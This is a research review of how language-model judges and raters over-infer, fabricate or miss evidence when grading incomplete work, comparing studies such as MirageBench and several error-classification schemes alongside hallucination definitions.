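In a university course on proofs, a model erred in the other direction. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, took 30 student answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment. The question had five parts, each building on the ones before. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer by choosing items from a rubric. The model also had the instructor's solution. Two copies of it graded each part, and a third chose between their results.

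The table shows how often each pair of graders chose the same rubric item for the quality of the solution.

| Graders compared | Part A | Part B | Part C | Part D | Part E | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 97% | 100% | 73% | 70% | 93% | 87% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 100% | 73% | 63% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 97% | 73% | 63% | 47% | 33% | 63% |

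On the last part, the two assistants agreed on 93% of the answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only a third. When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The model often disagreed with them because it treated a real mistake as more serious than they did. It also gave lower marks to students who skipped a few logical steps, even when the course allowed this, and sometimes to students whose approach differed from the instructor's.

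Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the assistants used discretion. They let skipped steps pass, interpreted what the student meant, and adjusted for mistakes carried over from earlier parts. In the study's second part, 13 other assistants ranked feedback without knowing who or what had written it. One disagreed with the model's suggestion that a student should explain more, saying the steps were already "pretty clear".

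The assistants also filled gaps, but they had better grounds for it. They knew the course's conventions, so they could reasonably treat a skipped step as one that students didn't have to write down. The model had that information only if the rubric or the instructor's solution supplied it. Still, two assistants who share a convention can both be too generous, so their agreement doesn't prove that the model was wrong. The study also covers only one question in one course, and o3-mini is now an old model.

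### What makes a model generous or strict?

Mittal and Arike's judges gave about 3 out of 4 for completeness to solutions with most of the middle removed, while o3-mini marked students down for skipping a few steps. One likely reason for the difference is that o3-mini had the instructor's full solution and could find missing steps by comparing it with the student's. Mittal and Arike's judges saw only the problem and the shortened solution, so they had to work out what should have been there. Comparison with the instructor's solution would also explain why o3-mini penalised students who took a different route.

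Scores also depend on the choice of model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. A school that changes models could therefore go from strict to lenient grading with the same instructions. In this study, rewording the rubric also changed which models were strictest on English essays, but not on Portuguese ones.

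The quality of the work also matters, since bunching raises the marks of weak essays and lowers those of strong ones. But the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much each factor contributes. A useful experiment would have o3-mini regrade the same 30 proofs without the instructor's solution, and then with a list of the steps that students may skip.

A judge can also over-infer when it gives a low mark. If it reads the pupil's "14 pens, so 36" and concludes that she cannot multiply, it goes as far beyond her words as if it had concluded that she understands discounts in general. A marker can take off a point for the missing line without claiming anything about what she can do. Models that try to infer people's feelings also read too much into both what a person wrote and what is missing.

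### From messages to feelings

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use teenagers' private messages to infer how they had answered questionnaires. The 80 participants came from a study of adolescent depression and suicide risk. They had donated their Instagram message archives and completed eight questionnaires on topics such as discrimination, support from friends and sleep. Ten open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, read each participant's messages from the 30 days before they answered and predicted their scores.

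The models did best when the questionnaire asked about something that can happen in a message. In the most successful setup, which searched the archive for everyday ways of expressing each topic, predicted and reported scores correlated at 0.38 for talking about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers, such as being blocked. The correlations were −0.22 for supportive messages from friends and −0.23 for problematic internet use. With about 80 participants, these small negative correlations could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the models could tell who had reported more support.

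A model can get fairly close to everyone's score by guessing near the average, without learning anything about the individual. When the models predicted how much participants compared themselves with other people, they were off by only 17% of the scale on average, but their predictions had a correlation of −0.14 with the real scores and varied less than half as much.

To see how the models used the messages, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 reasoning traces, half from low-error predictions and half from high-error ones. They labelled each sentence by what the model was doing. Reporting that some messages had timestamps after midnight counted as locating evidence. Inferring that the participant often messaged late at night counted as interpreting evidence and inferring behaviour, while inferring that the participant was distressed about sleep counted as interpreting evidence and inferring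 a feeling.

The table shows the share of all labels that each of these activities received, along with three others. A sentence could have two labels.

| What the model was doing | Low-error traces | High-error traces |
|---|---|---|
| Locating or quoting evidence | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Interpreting evidence | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Judging whether evidence supports an answer | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| Inferring behaviour beyond the evidence | 0.3% | 0.4% |
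| Inferring a feeling or likely answer beyond the evidence | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Expressing doubt | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Checking or correcting earlier reasoning | 26.4% | 21.0% |

The high-error traces contained more quoting of evidence and less doubt and checking, but hardly any more inferences about behaviour or feelings. Such inferences could still have affected scores. The 40 traces that two annotators coded independently had about 166 sentences each, so a share of 0.7% is one or two sentences per trace, and one sentence can be enough to decide a score. Some over-inferences may also have a different label, because a model can treat kind messages as proof of support without mentioning a feeling.

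In one high-error trace, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B found that friends had replied supportively, listened and offered practical help. It called these direct instances of support and reasoned that direct evidence meant a higher answer. It predicted 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the participant had reported 0. In another trace, gpt-oss-20b inferred from affectionate language and frequent conversations that a participant felt close to friends, and predicted the maximum of 7 for belonging. The participant had reported 2.

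Other errors came from inferring too much from what people's messages left out. One model predicted 0 for problematic social media use because it found no message linking social media to anxiety, withdrawal or avoiding other activities. The participant had reported 3.33 out of 4. People rarely message a friend to say that they are avoiding homework to stay online, so the lack of such messages is very weak evidence against problematic use.

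Ding and colleagues explain the support example by distinguishing between offering support and feeling supported. The distinction is sensible, but the questionnaire doesn't fit it neatly, because its items ask how often friends posted or messaged to help, to listen, or to show that the participant could count on them. A teenager who answered "never" despite several offers of help may not have experienced the offers as help, or may have forgotten them. The belonging questionnaire is a better example because it asks directly whether participants felt they belonged.

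The archives were incomplete as well. The questionnaires covered social media in general, while the models were given only Instagram messages, without the contents of photos or videos. In one case a model predicted 0 for support when the participant had reported 3.2, and some of that support may have come through another app.

The prompts allowed the models to answer "null" if the evidence was insufficient. But each final prediction was the median of the valid answers from five runs, and a null counted as invalid. If a model abstained three times and guessed twice, only the guesses counted. The method therefore gave no credit for abstaining, which may often have been the best answer. The researchers also chose not to read the messages, to protect the teenagers' privacy, so there is no human baseline to show whether a careful reader would have done better.

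### Profiles built from three facts

Models can go even further when a task calls for details about a person. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, created MirageBench, a test with 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts, such as "My cat Pixel knocked over my coffee this morning." Twelve models did six tasks for each person, including writing a dating profile and choosing a birthday present. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted 143,616 claims about these people, or about 13 per response, and sorted them into four categories:

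- A grounded claim restates a fact, such as that someone who went rock climbing enjoys it.
- A reasonable claim takes one common-sense step, such as that someone who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- A stereotype applies a generalisation about a group, such as that a software engineer's apartment has a modern and functional design.
- A fabricated claim has no support, such as that someone who climbs and has a cat wants to meet a person who shares their passion for adventure.

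Sun, Zhang and Sheng count the last two categories as over-inference, so the term includes claims with no basis at all as well as conclusions that are too strong for the person's words. On average, 41.6% of claims were over-inferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate at 35.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.4% and GPT-5.4-nano at 37.6%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest at 48.7%. In every model, fabrications were more common than stereotypes.

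The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Say what stresses the person most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
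| Choose a birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% |

A model can suggest a chalk bag for a climber without inventing anything, but it has to guess to describe the climber's home or to write a strong letter of recommendation from a remark about a cat. The letters praised "exceptional leadership" and the mentoring of junior colleagues, neither of which appeared in the three facts.

These rates probably exaggerate how much the models treated their inferences as true, or presented them as true to the user. The instructions called for specific, personalised answers, and the prompt for the letter added "Make it convincing." The prompt about the home asked what the model thought the home looked like, which invites a guess. One claim that Sun, Zhang and Sheng treat as a stereotype included the word "probably". A hedged guess that a prompt asked for is much less serious than a judge's unhedged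 claim that a pupil understands discounts.

When the prompt instead asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 0.7 to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. Sun, Zhang and Sheng conclude that the models can identify unwarranted inferences but make them anyway when the task encourages it. The size of the gap is uncertain because "incorrect" may not mean the same as "unsupported". A guess about someone's home can be unsupported and still be true. But the request probably matters a great deal, which is encouraging for model judges because judging is closer to listing what the text supports than to writing a dating profile.

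The models also made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied stereotypes, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The rate was 37.0% for these people and 44.8% for people who fitted a stereotype, and it was lower for the first group in all 12 models. Unusual facts may leave a model with fewer ready-made assumptions to draw on.

Models' checks of their own work were a poor guide to how they compared with other models. Qwen3-8B classified only 13.0% of its own claims as over-inferences, the lowest of any model, although it had the highest rate according to Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K2.5 classified 58.2% of its own claims this way, but its measured rate was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between rankings by self-classified and measured rates was −0.60, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The self-checks were more useful for comparing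 responses from the same model, since most models identified fairly well which of their own responses contained more unsupported claims.

Unsupported claims can also build up. In a small trial with two invented people, models kept a record of what they had learned over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's record grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Models had to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable, but GPT-5.5 apparently should have removed the lifestyle entry.

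MirageBench has no human baseline for its tasks, and a person writing a dating profile for a stranger would probably invent things too. A human annotator checked 400 of the classifications without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with 95% of its decisions about whether a claim was an over-inference. Claude was, if anything, slightly too lenient, accepting 14 claims that the annotator considered unsupported and rejecting six that the annotator accepted.

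### Turning a fragment into a full solution

People thinking aloud leave out even more than people writing to friends. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that 10 university students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said and instructed it to continue as a novice student would. In a second version, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the software's feedback.

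GPT-4.1's continuations were longer and more orderly than real speech. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," then reconstructed and solved the problem. After "Let's get the second hint", it wrote another full solution, although a student who asks for a second hint is probably stuck.

Borchers and colleagues measured this tendency with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when their meanings are closer. The model's continuations were closer to what the student had just said than the student's own next remark was, by 0.22 on average. With the extra context, the difference grew to 0.44. The model kept to the topic, while students changed direction or left thoughts unfinished. Its continuations bore little resemblance to what the students actually said next, with similarities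 averaging 0.16 and 0.19.

The prompt for these continuations asked the model to write a student's next thought, not to make a judgment. In a separate task, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. Students got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69% with only the last remark and rose to 83% with the extra context. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, also overestimated how often students would be right.

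Asking a simple yes-or-no question reduced the optimism but did not make the predictions useful. When given the last remark, GPT-4.1 predicted success for 42% of steps and was right 54% of the time. With the extra context, it predicted success for 56% and was right 53% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right about 64% of the time.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contains many polished solutions by experts and few hesitant attempts by beginners, although they did not test this. Their sample was small. They also deliberately kept the prompts simple, and a prompt that described how novices think might have done better. They didn't ask teachers to make the same predictions. Human experts often overestimate what beginners know (the expert blind spot), so a chemistry teacher who heard "Two atoms" might have been too optimistic as well.

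## How have researchers classified these errors?

Most classification schemes distinguish concluding too much from concluding too little. Fewer distinguish evidence that a model invented from real evidence that it read too much into, and those that do define the boundary differently. The two are hard to tell apart partly because doing so requires the model's explanation, and researchers often have only its score.

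### Over-interpretation and hallucination in course documents

*Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human annotators on a task much like grading, which was to decide from a document whether a university course develops a general skill, such as collaboration or critical thinking. The four models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. The study used 200 documents, ranging from short catalogue descriptions to full assignment instructions, and 38 skills, which makes 7,600 scores.

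Annotators and models gave a score of 3 if the document explicitly stated the skill as an objective, 2 if a reader could reasonably infer it, 1 if there was only a vague hint of it, and 0 if the skill was clearly unrelated to the course. They could also abstain by answering NA if the skill might be relevant but the document had too little information to tell.

Xu and colleagues looked through cases where the models and annotators disagreed, and found four kinds of error.

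| Error | Description in the study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-interpretation | Models "tend to overinterpret available content" | GPT-4o gave a chemistry survey course 1 for collaboration. The annotators gave it 0. |
| Failure to detect relevant information | Models "may overlook such nuanced evidence" | GPT-4o answered NA on deductive reasoning for a history course with essays comparing sources. The annotators gave it 1. |
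| Hallucination | "confident predictions even when the text offers little to no evidence" | Llama 3 8B gave an introductory chemistry course 2 for cooperation. The annotators answered NA. |
| Failure to generate a response | "the model fails to return any prediction" | GPT-3.5 gave no score on originality for a writing course. The annotators gave it 1. |

They found over-interpretation in every model and every type of document. Missed evidence was common in long documents, and hallucination was more common in short descriptions and class schedules. They didn't report counts, so we can't tell which error was most frequent overall.

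Their clearest case of over-interpretation involves exams. When a document mentioned an exam, the models tended to assume it was written and credited the course with developing writing skills. The annotators were more cautious because exams take many forms. This is over-inference rather than hallucinated evidence because the document does mention an exam.

The difference between over-interpretation and hallucination is much less clear in the two chemistry examples. The first description, labeled over-interpretation, lists topics such as molecular structure and mentions no activities. The second, labeled hallucination, mentions a laboratory, where students often work together, so the model's inference arguably had more basis in the text. The paper also presents the second example as a success for a new prompt, but with that prompt the model's score rose from 2 to 3, further from the annotators'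 view that there was too little information.

The prompts also told the models to give scores without explanations, so a 2 for cooperation could come from a model that imagined a group project or from one that read too much into the word "laboratory". Xu and colleagues' hallucination category therefore describes how little evidence the document contained, and can't establish that the model invented any. A later part of the study, in which models first summarised each document, provides better evidence of invention. GPT-3.5's summaries often included teaching activities that the document didn't mention, which anyone could check by comparing the two texts.

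### Beliefs that a conversation does not support

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, could check models' inferences against video recordings of pairs of people doing a search task. In each pair, a searcher walked around a building wearing a camera while a director gave spoken instructions using a map that contained errors.

Three models read transcripts of six conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, they recorded any change in what each person believed, wanted or had agreed to do. Two students did the same without seeing video of the conversations, then settled their disagreements. The ground truth was an account written by people who had seen the video.

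A model acting as judge then compared each account with the ground truth and sorted the mismatches into four types. Its instructions defined them roughly as follows:

- In a contradiction, one account includes a belief and the other includes its opposite.
- A false belief conflicts with the known facts.
- An unsupported belief is one that the context and the ground truth neither confirm nor rule out.
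- An omission is a belief or goal in the ground truth that the other account leaves out.

Adding up the six conversations gives these totals:

| Type | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

People had the fewest unsupported beliefs but the most contradictions. This suggests that they speculated less than the models but were still often wrong about what was going on.

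The comparison is rough because each model judged its own account, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the mismatches reported for one conversation and found that 88% of those in o3-mini's account were real, compared with 52% of those in the people's. The people's totals are therefore probably too high, and their already low number of unsupported beliefs is probably even lower. But the check didn't cover mismatches that the judges missed, and a model may be bad at spotting mismatches in its own account.

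The types also overlap. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe them as mutually exclusive, but the judge's instructions allowed more than one type per mismatch. The instructions' example of a false belief, that the searcher is not in a room when the ground truth puts the searcher there, is also a contradiction. This overlap may be one reason the judges reported so few false beliefs. The paper also defines a contradiction in a different way, as opposing beliefs held by the searcher and the director. Such a contradiction need not be an error by the model, because a director with a faulty map may really disagree with the searcher.

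The "unsupported" label also covers some reasonable inferences. In one case, the director asked whether there was a door straight ahead, and o3-mini recorded that the director's goal was to confirm features of the building to navigate. The judge called this unsupported because the ground truth recorded no new goal, even though people usually ask such questions to help them navigate.

Omissions have a similar problem. People who watched the video could record things that nobody mentioned aloud. A model with only the transcript was right to leave these out, but the scheme still counts them as omissions.

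### Refusing an inference that the text supports

A judge can also be too cautious about inferring what a text doesn't state. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) covers 58 papers related to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a typical test, Sally leaves a marble in one place and someone moves it while she is away. The right answer is that she will look for it where she left it, although the story never says so.

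The review takes the term "conservative error" from Ma and colleagues, who use it for a model's failure to infer a belief on the grounds that there isn't enough information. In their example, a model replied that the context didn't show where Juanita would look for a towel when she returned. They contrast this with hallucination errors, in which the model's answer includes made-up information.

The review also lists five types of error from a benchmark called Hi-ToM. One is hallucination, and the others are:

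- insufficient reasoning depth, such as answering where Anne is when the question was where John thinks she is
- commonsense errors, such as assuming that someone who has left a closed room can still see inside
- temporal ignorance, which means ignoring or confusing the order of events
- spurious causal inference, which means claiming that one event caused another when the two are unrelated

Spurious causal inference is the closest to over-inference, because both events may be in the story even though the link between them is not.

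In the pens example, a judge would make a conservative error if it marked the $36 price as impossible to verify because the pupil hadn't shown the multiplication, even though the problem contains every number needed to check it. The models in the review are too old to show how common this error is today, but a classification scheme still needs a category for it. Otherwise, a judge that always abstains would appear to make no errors.

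*Mind the Motions* (2025), a test of how models read body language, distinguishes three kinds of error. Over-interpretation means finding psychological meaning in a movement that has none, and under-interpretation means missing a meaning that is there. Over-interpretation was far more common. The third kind is recognising that a movement is meaningful but explaining it wrongly, such as taking nervous tapping for boredom. Smaller models made this error more often.

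### Faults in the solver's reasoning

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) classified errors in the reasoning that a judge reads, not in the judge's comments. Six models answered factual questions about subjects such as history and politics in six languages. The researchers translated the reasoning into English where necessary and removed the final answers. They then had a judge, Llama 4 Scout, identify which answer the remaining reasoning supported and label any errors using a list of types based on human annotators' observations.

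Across about 65,000 traces, the most common errors concerned evidence. Ambiguous facts, which are too vague to support the conclusion, made up 24% of the errors, and unsupported claims, which lack explanation or data, made up 23%. Illogical leaps, in which the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, made up 18%. They are much like over-inference. Unsupported claims differ from hallucinated evidence because they may be true and widely known.

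The high share of unsupported claims may partly reflect a strict rule. In one example, the judge labelled the claim that Africa had the fastest population growth as unsupported because the trace gave no data. But these questions mostly test recall, so a solver can do little more than state the fact. Yeadon and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule for physics solutions, where annotators did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was incomplete.

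The same example shows that the judge, Llama 4 Scout, could misread a trace. The trace rejected option A, which said that Africa had the lowest economic growth, and chose option D, which said that its growth was steady, but the judge recorded that the trace supported A. On 24 traces where two human annotators had agreed on the answer, the judge matched them only 62.5% of the time. The same judge produced the percentages for each type of error, so they are only approximate.

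### The schemes side by side

Three schemes from earlier sections are also relevant to the difference between inventing evidence and over-interpreting real evidence. In VAIR, Sun and colleagues had no separate category for invented evidence, so they classed the equation that GPT 6 Astra wrongly credited to a student as forced rationalisation.

Ding and colleagues separated finding evidence in teenagers' messages from interpreting it. They did not read the messages, so they would probably have counted an invented quotation as finding evidence.

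MirageBench comes closest to distinguishing hallucinated evidence from over-inference, because it separates stereotypes from fabricated claims. But applying a stereotype is only one form of over-inference. A model can also infer from one correct answer that a pupil understands discounts in general, and this error does not clearly fit any of MirageBench's categories.

| Scheme | What is judged | What it is checked against | Are invention and over-inference separate? | Does missed evidence count? | Coder agreement |
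|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Scores for skills in course documents | Annotators' scores | In name, but the examples overlap | Yes | κ of 0.92 and 0.94 after revising the rules, for scores only |
| Kowalyshyn and Scheutz | Accounts of two people's beliefs and goals | An account by people who saw the video | No | Yes, as omissions | 52 to 88% of reported mismatches were real in one conversation |
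| Sarıtaş and colleagues | Answers about characters' beliefs | The story | Partly | Yes, as conservative errors | None given |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Models' reasoning traces | The question and the trace itself | Partly | No | κ of 0.70 for the answer the trace supports |
| VAIR | Judges' reasoning about flawed solutions | The planted flaw | No | Yes, as blind endorsement | 74% between the researchers and the labelling model |
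| MirageBench | Claims about invented people | Three facts about each person | Partly | No | 95% on whether a claim was an over-inference |
| Ding and colleagues | Sentences in reasoning traces | What the model was doing in each sentence | No | No | Two annotators coded 40 traces independently |

κ is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Most of the figures in the last column describe agreement on a score, an answer or a yes-or-no question, not on the type of error.

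### Sorting the five comments

The pens example shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Suppose the pupil who wrote "14 pens, so 36" later explains that she subtracted two pens from the fourteen and multiplied 12 by 3. Her explanation can serve the same purpose as the video in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's scheme, but Xu and colleagues' scheme uses only what she wrote.

| Comment | Curriculum scheme | Dialogue scheme |
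|---|---|---|
| She does not show the multiplication. | No error | No error |
| She probably multiplied and then subtracted. | No error | False belief |
| She understands discounts in general. | Over-interpretation | Unsupported belief |
| She wrote "42 − 6 = 36". | Hallucination | Contradiction or false belief |
| Her second line is wrong. | Hallucination | Contradiction or false belief |

The most important disagreement is about the second comment, a sensible guess from what was on the page that turned out to be wrong. The curriculum scheme accepts a guess if the text reasonably supports it, while the dialogue scheme requires it to match what really happened. If she had multiplied 14 by 3 and subtracted 6, the same comment would have been correct under both. The dialogue scheme also makes little allowance for "probably", because it required fixed phrases such as "The searcher believes".

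The dialogue scheme would penalise even a judge that made only the first comment. It would count leaving out the calculation 12 × 3 as an omission because her explanation includes it, even though it isn't on the page.

The curriculum scheme has its own difficulty with the third comment, because the evidence for it is so thin that a coder could reasonably call it a hallucination instead. The dialogue scheme avoids this problem by using a single label for everything that can't be confirmed, but that label doesn't show whether the judge invented anything.

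### Do people agree on the labels?

Raw agreement can be misleading when there are few labels to choose from. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ovalle and colleagues' two annotators agreed 80% of the time on which answer a trace supported (kappa 0.70) and 79% of the time on whether it contained enough information (kappa 0.53). These figures imply chance agreement of about 33% on the first question and 55% on the second, so the annotators' judgments were less reliable on the second question even though the raw agreement was nearly the same.

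The physics study gives the strongest reason for caution about detailed error types. In a pilot, six annotators each read 18 solutions and recorded whether the final answer was right, where the first error was, how coherent the reasoning was and what type of error it contained. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error.

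Yeadon and colleagues dropped the questions about error type and coherence from the main study. Two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of the 98 judgements about type, and 92.2% of the coherence ratings were the same. Agreement on coherence would have meant little, because two people who each picked the usual rating at random 92.2% of the time would agree in about 85% of cases.

The collapse into two types shows that a long list of types may add little information in practice. It doesn't prove that the annotators disagreed about the types, because most errors in these solutions may really have been of two kinds. Eighteen solutions are also too few to show whether the other types were useful.

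Xu and colleagues' annotators had trouble with a simpler distinction, between 0 for a clearly unrelated skill and NA for too little information. In the first round, kappa was 0.84 for one of the three lists of skills but only 0.29 and 0.17 for the other two. Most of the disagreements were about whether the subject and type of course should count as evidence. The researchers then added a rule that a skill clearly outside the scope of the course gets 0, while one that might be relevant but lacks evidence gets NA. When the annotators rescored the same documents, the two low kappas rose to 0.94 and 0.92. Discussing those documents probably helped, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

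The models also had difficulty with this distinction. When Xu and colleagues merged 0 and NA into one category, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.7%, so in about 12% of cases its only mistake was to confuse the two. Telling "it isn't there" from "I can't tell" is central to judging incomplete reasoning, and a scheme that merges them can't measure whether a judge can do it.

### A smaller set of distinctions

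*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) recommends starting with a few error types and adding subtypes only for mistakes that keep recurring. It found two main errors when models labelled text: misinterpreting a label's definition, and applying a label to a passage that discusses a criterion without using it. A judge would make the second error if it gave the pupil credit for multiplying because she wrote "Do I have to show the multiplication?"

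The following set is a synthesis of the schemes above, and none of the studies tested it. It consists of three questions about a judge's comment:

1. Does the comment report anything that isn't in the text? If so, it contains hallucinated evidence.
2. Does it conclude more than the text supports? If so, it contains an over-inference.
3. Does it conclude less than the text supports? If so, the judge has missed evidence or refused a warranted inference.

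The hallucination categories in the curriculum and theory-of-mind schemes support the first question, as do MirageBench's fabricated claims, although each sets the boundary differently. The second has the broadest support and matches a principle in *MiraMind* (2025), a test of reasoning about mental health, that the strength of a claim should be proportional to the evidence. The third combines missed evidence with conservative errors, because a bare "NA" looks the same whether the judge overlooked a clue or saw it and was too cautious.

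Other errors fit under these questions. A judge with omission blindness concludes more than the text supports when it calls "14 pens, so 36" complete. A judge that fills the gap hallucinates evidence if it claims that the pupil wrote the missing line, and over-infers if it states as fact that she must have worked it out that way.

Coders should answer each question separately, since one comment can contain several errors. For example, "She wrote 42 − 6 = 36, so she understands discounts in general" contains an invented line and a conclusion that would be too strong even if the line were real. Coders should also record separately whether a conclusion turned out to be true, so that a careful guess isn't counted as an error just because it was wrong.

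Coders should find the first question easiest to agree on, as long as they have the judge's explanation as well as its score. The other two require them to decide how much a few words can support. Xu and colleagues' annotators needed an explicit rule for that, and coders using these questions would probably need one too.

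## How do these errors compare with hallucination in other tasks?

Hallucinated evidence is close to hallucination in other tasks, because the judge reports something its source does not contain. Over-inference fits the usual definitions less well, since an unsupported conclusion can be true, and omission blindness barely fits them at all. Published rates can't show which task is worst, because they have different denominators.

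### Contradicting a source or going beyond it

The standard division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic grew out of research on tasks such as summarising. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. In its example, the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, according to the source article. Giving the year as 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, while mentioning Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't discuss them. The addition may be true, and the survey accepts that such background can make a summary more informative.

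In these terms, "She wrote 42 − 6 = 36" is intrinsic, because the pupil's page shows that she didn't. "She understands discounts in general" is extrinsic, because "14 pens, so 36" neither confirms it nor rules it out. "She probably multiplied and then subtracted" is also extrinsic, so the extrinsic category includes both careful guesses and wild ones.

To label the judge's comment intrinsic or extrinsic, a coder also has to know whether the pupil's page is complete. If a scanner cut off the bottom of the page, "Her second line is wrong" no longer contradicts the source, because she may have written a second line and made a mistake in it. The judge has still hallucinated evidence, since it reported a line that was not in its input.

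Researchers also define hallucination and its types differently. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and call anything the input doesn't support intrinsic. Their categories overlap a little, because they also describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones that the input can neither support nor refute. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to a chosen reference, such as a document or a database, so a claim whose truth the reference leaves unknown doesn't count.

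The table applies the three definitions to the pupil's page, assuming that the page is complete.

| Definition | "She wrote 42 − 6 = 36" | "She understands discounts in general" |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, with some overlap |
| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

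Liu and colleagues trace such disagreements to choices that researchers often leave unstated, including what to use as the reference and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

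Judging experiments involve the same choices. Yeadon and colleagues gave judges a false reference answer. A judge that rejected a sound solution was wrong about the physics, but it had followed the prompt's rule about which source to trust.

### What each task measures

| Task | What researchers compare the output with | What they usually count |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without sources | A reference answer | Wrong answers |
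| Summarising | The source document | False or unsupported claims, or summaries containing one |
| Answering from retrieved documents | The documents, and sometimes outside facts | Claims or answers that misrepresent them |
| Multi-step questions | The answer and the steps needed to reach it | Wrong, missing or unnecessary steps |
| Judging reasoning | Expert verdicts or planted flaws | Wrong verdicts |

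Summarising is the closest of these tasks to judging. A judge's explanation is partly a summary of someone's work, and a reader can check it against that work. But most judging studies score only the verdict, so they don't produce a hallucination rate that can be compared with those for summaries.

### Guessing at facts

The best recent figures for factual questions come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers give the models no documents or tools, and tell them to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

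Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

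Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

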